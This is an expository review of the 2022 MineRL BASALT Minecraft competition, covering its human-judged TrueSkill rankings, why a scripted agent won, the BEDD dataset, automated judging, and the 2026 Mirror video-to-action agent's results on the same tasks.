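| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
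| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp won mostly because it scored far above every other team on the waterfall and house tasks. It also came first at animal pens, by a smaller margin, and second to UniTeam at finding caves. Its waterfall score was about two-thirds of the way from the baseline's to the weaker human player's, while its animal pen score was less than a fifth of the way.

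In the text of the retrospective, Milani and colleagues give GoUp's overall score as 2.09, but the four scores in their table average 0.73 and add up to 2.91. This doesn't affect the ranking, since UniTeam's four scores add up to 0.52. Eight teams beat the baseline, and the lowest of them, Li_and_Ivan, beat it by 0.01.

AIcrowd had announced a $100,000 "Blue Sky award" for human-level performance on at least three of the four tasks, but no agent came close to winning it. To reach human level on a task, an agent had to produce attempts that the judges preferred to human demonstrations at least half the time, which would give it a rating about equal to a person's. In 2022 the best agent on each task was rated below the weaker of the two human players by 1.38 points at finding caves, 0.73 at waterfalls, 2.18 at animal pens and 1.17 at houses. The two players were organisers with expert knowledge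 of the game, so they may have set a higher standard than the paid demonstrators would have. Even so, GoUp came within a point of the weaker player on only one task, and the award required human-level performance on three.

### What the detailed questions add

Teams could not learn what their agents did badly from an overall choice alone, so the organisers also asked about particular parts of each task. Some questions were close to factual, such as whether a pen had a gate and held at least two animals of the same kind. Others called for taste or interpretation, such as which house better matched the style of the village or which player seemed more human-like. The dataset contains 27,905 comparisons, including the answers to these questions.

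In the BEDD paper, Milani and colleagues analysed the answers for the two people, GoUp, UniTeam, the baseline and the random agent. No agent did better than the people on any question. GoUp made waterfalls at a rate closer to the human rate, but did poorly on all the other waterfall questions, including whether it had chosen a good place and taken a good picture. This fits GoUp's design, since a script can pour water reliably once the agent reaches a mountain top, but no component learned from people which waterfalls are beautiful. A test only of whether a waterfall existed would have missed the part of the task that the organisers had deliberately made fuzzy.

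In the cave task, the judges thought GoUp's agent was reasonably good at searching and at going to places likely to have caves, but it still struggled to find them. Milani and colleagues suspected that its cave detector was at fault. GoUp could not have learned from the overall score whether to improve the detector or the model that moved the agent.

The random agent's scores help check the judges. It should score badly on every question except whether it damaged the village, since an agent that achieves nothing also tends to do little damage. Milani and colleagues recommended this check for any new evaluation.

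They also ran the written reasons through software that classifies text as positive, neutral or negative. About 92% of the reasons were positive in comparisons that included one of the people, against 74% for GoUp, 66% for UniTeam, 65% for the baseline and 63% for the random agent. Only the differences between the people and the agents were statistically significant. The tone of the reasons is therefore a poor substitute for asking judges which video was better. It did not reliably separate GoUp from the random agent, although the judges' choices put them more than two points apart.

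### How reliable are the scores?

A draw reveals little about which agent is better. Judges called 80% of comparisons a draw in 2021, but in 2022 the rate fell to 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls, and 44% each for pens and houses. The organisers collected extra answers for pens and houses to make up for the higher draw rate.

Milani and colleagues treated the fall as a good sign for the method, but noted that the judges had changed too. In 2021 the judges were a small group of hired contractors. The 2022 group was larger, had to justify each choice in writing, and had its worst answers removed. The 2022 field also included two expert players and a random agent, and comparisons with these are easier to judge than comparisons between two similar agents. The drop therefore probably reflects a mixture of better agents, more careful judges and easier comparisons, whose effects can't be separated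 using the published figures.

The scores cannot show that agents improved between 2021 and 2022 because, as Shah and colleagues had warned, a TrueSkill score is meaningful only within the group in which an agent competed. KAIROS won in 2021 with 0.67 and GoUp won in 2022 with 0.73, but in 2021 zero was the average of the teams and the baseline. The 2022 scores make sense only if the average also included the two people, who raised it so much that eight of the eleven listed teams scored below it. The videos are better evidence of progress. All the 2022 agents could find their way around the world, and they differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. Much of the ability to navigate presumably came from VPT.

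Small score differences within one year also call for caution. Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging might well have reordered the top three in 2021, because their scores were so close. GoUp's lead in 2022 is much larger, but the teams from fourth to eleventh place all scored between −0.15 and −0.38, so it would be unwise to conclude much from their order. KAIROS, for example, finished only 0.04 below the baseline.

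Judges can also agree and still miss what matters. In the 2021 proposal, Shah and colleagues accepted that judges might overlook important qualities or give too much weight to trivial ones, but they did not think this was a major problem for a contest, in which teams are supposed to aim at whatever the judges prefer. They added that in a real application, someone would have to make sure that the judges' opinions reflected real value.

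### Why a scripted agent could win

The contest was meant to encourage learning from human feedback, but the judges measured how well agents did the tasks. GoUp relied heavily on hand-written code and came first. KAIROS designed a new algorithm that learned from demonstrations and comparisons, which was much closer to what the organisers had in mind, but came ninth of the eleven teams in the table. KABasalt, the other prize-winner that set out to learn from comparisons, came last.

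The organisers had taken this risk knowingly. Shah and colleagues argued in the proposal that people can build AI systems however they like in the real world, so the contest should have as few restrictions as possible. On this view, there was no reason to ban hand-written rules, which engineers use all the time, and any agent that did a fuzzy task well counted as progress, however it worked.

There was also a practical argument. MineRL Diamond, the sister contest, had strict rules against building in human knowledge of the game, so its organisers had to check that teams complied and keep explaining what was allowed. In the first BASALT contest, by contrast, Shah and colleagues received hardly any questions about the rules.

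The organisers had hoped that counting all four tasks would discourage scripts, but four tasks were few enough to script one by one, as KAIROS did in 2021 and GoUp in 2022. Scripting would have taken far more work if the contest had included dozens of tasks, or tasks that teams did not know in advance.

A general method could still rank highly, though. UniTeam used the same search procedure for every task, with no scripted building, and came second. Learning from comparisons did badly in 2022, but this is weak evidence against the approach as a whole because it comes from two teams whose systems were unfinished or very ambitious.

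In the retrospective, Milani and colleagues acknowledged that there is usually some way to place high in such contests without meaningfully following the intent. They wrote that organizers could either restrict the methods, which takes extra work, or allow all methods and award separate prizes for interesting research. They chose the second approach, which lets organizers adjust the balance between the two kinds of prize. In 2022 the ranking still carried almost three times as much prize money as research did.

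Their main recommendation for future contests was to supply a varied set of baselines, so that teams would have working examples of the methods the organisers wanted to see. This would have helped KABasalt, which spent much of its time making existing libraries work with VPT. But Shah and colleagues had already asked for more baselines after the 2021 contest, and the one supplied for the main tasks in 2022 again used behavioural cloning. More baselines would make learning from comparisons easier to try, but a team that only wanted the first prize would still have a strong incentive to write scripts.

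## What happened at the results session, and what became of the benchmark?

The organisers presented preliminary results online on 6 December 2022 and announced the winners the following March. In 2023 they released the contest's recordings and judgements for other researchers to use. They do not seem to have held a third contest. The most recent test of agents on the BASALT tasks, from October 2026, used fixed success criteria instead of human judges.

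### The results session

NeurIPS (2022) listed the session for 5:00 to 8:00 AM without giving a time zone. Another competition was also listed, with a 7:00 AM start, and began at 13:00 UTC according to its own programme, so the listed times are six hours behind UTC. This matches New Orleans, where NeurIPS had held its in-person events the week before. The BASALT session was therefore scheduled for 11:00 to 14:00 UTC, around midday in Europe, where three of the five prize-winning teams were based.

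*Fifteen-minute Competition Overview Video*, presented by eight of the nine organisers, including Galbraith and Kanervisto, introduced the contest. NeurIPS's *Competition results and highlights* was next to cover the preliminary results and highlights of the judging so far, including surprising decisions by the judges. For NeurIPS's *Solutions for solving BASALT's fuzzy tasks by participants*, the organisers invited teams to explain their agents in slots of five to ten minutes. The session closed with a panel, NeurIPS's *Retrospective reminiscing with organizers and participants*, on what had gone well or badly, what nobody had expected, and what it was like to compete.

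There seems to be no public recording, transcript or attendee's account of the session, so it is unclear which of the judges' decisions surprised the organisers. Readers can still watch the prize-winning agents attempt each task in a YouTube playlist linked from the retrospective by Milani and colleagues.

The final results came three months after the session. Bielefeld University, which had two researchers on UniTeam, reported on 16 March 2023 that the organisers had announced the winners that month.

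### BEDD: the contest as a public benchmark

In December 2023 Milani and the other organisers published BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, so that other researchers could train agents on the same demonstrations and compare them with the 2022 agents without running another contest.

Twenty contractors had recorded most of the demonstrations between April and July 2022, for $20 an hour. Three members of the BASALT team added some of their own.

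| Task | Videos | Hours | Average attempt | Attempts the player ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 91 | 60 seconds | 93% |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,230 | 97 | 84 seconds | 98% |
| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 2,833 | 89 | 119 seconds | 95% |
| BuildVillageHouse | 1,399 | 85 | 391 seconds | 92% |
| Total | 13,928 | 361 | 99 seconds | 95% |

The total conflicts with the retrospective's figure of "over 600h" of demonstrations. The smaller figure is almost certainly right for the released data. BEDD contains 26 million frames, which last 361 hours at 20 frames per second. The $10,000 budget for contractors would also have paid for only 500 hours. The larger figure may be a mistaken reference to the size of the files, 651 GB, but neither paper explains the difference.

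Milani and colleagues counted a demonstration as successful if the player ended the game by hand, instead of dying or running out of time. Under this loose test, one FindCave recording passes although it lasts less than two seconds, probably because of a misclick. In 67 others, the player finds a cave, explores it, leaves and looks for another. An agent that imitates these recordings could learn to leave the cave it was supposed to stop in. Milani and colleagues estimated that such oddities make up less than 1% of the dataset, though they had not checked all of it by hand.

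BEDD also contains the 3,049 comparisons from the final judging and the videos the judges watched, which serve as a standing leaderboard. A researcher with a new agent records it in the same test worlds and asks people to compare its videos with those of the 17 existing players. TrueSkill then rates the new agent on the same scale, so nobody has to pay for the original comparisons again. The release also includes the judging website and code for training a first agent, which uses VPT embeddings much as voggite did in the contest.

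On an older MineRL task, obtaining a diamond, researchers had often claimed success after giving the agent information from inside the game, simplifying its controls or changing how the game worked. To prevent this, Milani and colleagues set out five rules for BASALT:

1. The agent may use only the image on the screen.
2. Researchers may not modify the game environment.
3. They may simplify the controls if they do so for every method they compare.
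4. They must rate agents with TrueSkill, using the eleven test worlds listed for each task.
5. People must make the final judgements.

None of these rules forbids scripts, so an agent like GoUp's would still qualify. The test worlds are also public now, so a team could tune its agent to them.

Milani and colleagues preferred to have judges compare attempts rather than mark each one separately, because partial success is hard to score. A judge may struggle to mark a pen with a gate and only one animal, but can usually say whether it is better than another team's attempt.

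### Automated judges

Judging in 2022 cost almost $15,000, far too much to repeat every time a developer changes an agent. Milani and colleagues therefore proposed using automated judging during development. A developer could train a model on BEDD's comparisons to predict which of two videos people would prefer, and use it for quick feedback. Human judges would still do the final evaluation.

They also suggested simpler warning signs. Demonstrators clicked the right mouse button, which places blocks, about 180 times per house and 20 to 40 times per waterfall or pen. An agent that never clicks it has probably built nothing. But Milani and colleagues warned developers not to train agents to raise such counts, because agents can easily exploit them. An agent rewarded for clicking could score well without building anything that looks like a house.

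Models that can watch video have since made automated judging more practical. *PlaySuite* (2026), a benchmark built on small independent games, compared four such models with six people on 60 gameplay recordings. The people did not know which AI model was playing. Each judge rated the player's progress on a five-level scale and answered nine yes-or-no questions about milestones.

| Judge | Agreed with a person within one level | Agreed with a person on milestones |
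|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.6% | 83.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 77.3% | 82.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 81.2% | 77.9% |

Two people agreed within one level 93.0% of the time, so the Qwen models came close to the human rate. But this measure is lenient, since two judges picking levels at random would agree within one level 52% of the time. The models also judged how far a player had got, which is more like checking whether an agent found a cave than judging whether its waterfall is beautiful. BEDD's comparisons could test models on the second, harder kind of judgment, but no one seems to have published such a test.

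### Work on Minecraft agents after the contest

The organisers wrote in BEDD that they had completed two years of competitions and did not intend to add more data. Researchers who continued to develop methods from the contests used tests that did not need human judges. UniTeam counted the caves its agent found. Novoseller and colleagues tested DIP-RL, an extension of NotYourRL's method from the 2021 contest, on chopping trees, a task with a reward function.

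Other Minecraft researchers have favoured tasks with checkable results. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) tested a new agent, based on a model that handles both images and text, on jobs such as mining oak logs and obsidian. *MineExplorer* (2026) uses rules to score agents on chains of sub-tasks. To check the rules, people watched videos of Claude Opus 4.6 playing and judged whether it had completed each step.

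Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, returned to the BASALT tasks with an agent called Mirror. Its design is close to the "GPT-3 for Minecraft" that Shah had sketched in 2021. Mirror works as follows:

1. A video model with 14 billion parameters, the planner, trains on about 2,900 hours of Minecraft video from OpenAI's contractors. It then trains further on the demonstrations for one BASALT task, using the pictures but not the recorded actions.
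2. During play, the planner looks at the last few seconds and generates the next 1.6 seconds as a demonstrator might have played them.
3. A much smaller action model guesses which keys and mouse movements would produce that video. The agent carries out the guess with some random variation.
4. The action model trains on what actually happened, and the planner makes a new plan from wherever the agent ended up.

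In symbols, the agent chooses its action $a_t$ by

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_{\text{VP}}(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}), \qquad a_t \sim p_{\text{V2A}}(\cdot \mid o_{\le t}, \hat{o}_{t+1})$$

where $o_{\le t}$ stands for the frames so far, $\hat{o}_{t+1}$ for the planned next frame, $p_{\text{VP}}$ for the planner and $p_{\text{V2A}}$ for the action model. Training then maximises

$$\log p_{\text{V2A}}(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, o_{t+1})$$

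which contains the frame that really followed, $o_{t+1}$, in place of the planned one. Early on, the real frame may look nothing like the plan, but it still shows correctly what the action does.

If the plan shows a block breaking but the agent has never mined one, it may press the wrong button. The block then stays in place, and the planner keeps proposing the same thing until random variation produces the right action, which gives the action model an example to learn from. Mirror's action model learned enough for the BASALT tests from five hours of its own play, whereas VPT's labelling model had needed almost 2,000 hours of recorded human actions to learn the same kind of mapping.

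### Results on the BASALT tasks in 2026

Ryu and colleagues ran Mirror and several older agents in each task's eleven test worlds. They also tried a version of Mirror whose action model learned from recorded human actions.

| Agent | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, own play only | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with human actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
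| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VPT, fine-tuned by behavioural cloning | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JARVIS-VLA | 36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEVE-1, GROOT and OpenHA (each) | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Ryu and colleagues classed the Minecraft agents STEVE-1, GROOT and OpenHA, along with JARVIS-VLA, as vision-language-action models. These agents struggled to follow the task descriptions. GoUp's scripts were brittle and could, for example, pour the water and then freeze once the agent was underwater. Mirror's data included people swimming out of such situations, and it did the same.

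Mirror's success rate at finding caves was 91%, close to the human rate of 95%. The agents' percentages are consistent with one attempt per world, so each world counts for about nine percentage points, and the gap could easily be chance. In their abstract, Ryu and colleagues write that Mirror outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks. This holds for caves, but without human actions Mirror only equalled GoUp at waterfalls, and GoUp was far better at houses.

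Ryu and colleagues suspect that the planner limits Mirror more than the action model does. In a separate experiment, they replaced the planner with a VPT agent playing ahead in a copy of the game. The action model then learned to collect diamonds after about 80 hours of play, which it had not learned to do with the video planner. If the same holds for pens and houses, better video models could improve Mirror without new recordings of human actions.

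Mirror can also follow some written instructions, the last step in Shah's sketch. Ryu and colleagues gave it ten short instructions in two unfamiliar worlds, without training it for any of them, and it succeeded 64% of the time. It always chopped down a tree when told to, entered a cave in half of its attempts and never lit up a cave. These tasks lasted about 30 seconds and were much simpler than a BASALT task. For the BASALT tests, the planner learned each task from demonstrations and received no written description.

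The success criteria were also much simpler than the judges' task in 2022. An agent passed FindCave by entering a cave or ravine, whereas in the contest it also had to recognise that it was inside and end the game. It passed MakeWaterfall by pouring the water and finishing with the waterfall in view, regardless of how it looked. By these criteria, GoUp succeeded at building houses in 91% of the worlds, against 100% for people, but the judges in 2022 had rated its houses 1.17 points below those of the weaker human player.

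No published test seems to have used human judges to assess agents developed since the contest on the BASALT tasks, so it is unknown whether any would now match the two expert players. The zeros for pens and houses do not answer this either, because Ryu and colleagues compared Mirror with specialised Minecraft agents and did not test general-purpose models such as the one that played in *MineExplorer*.
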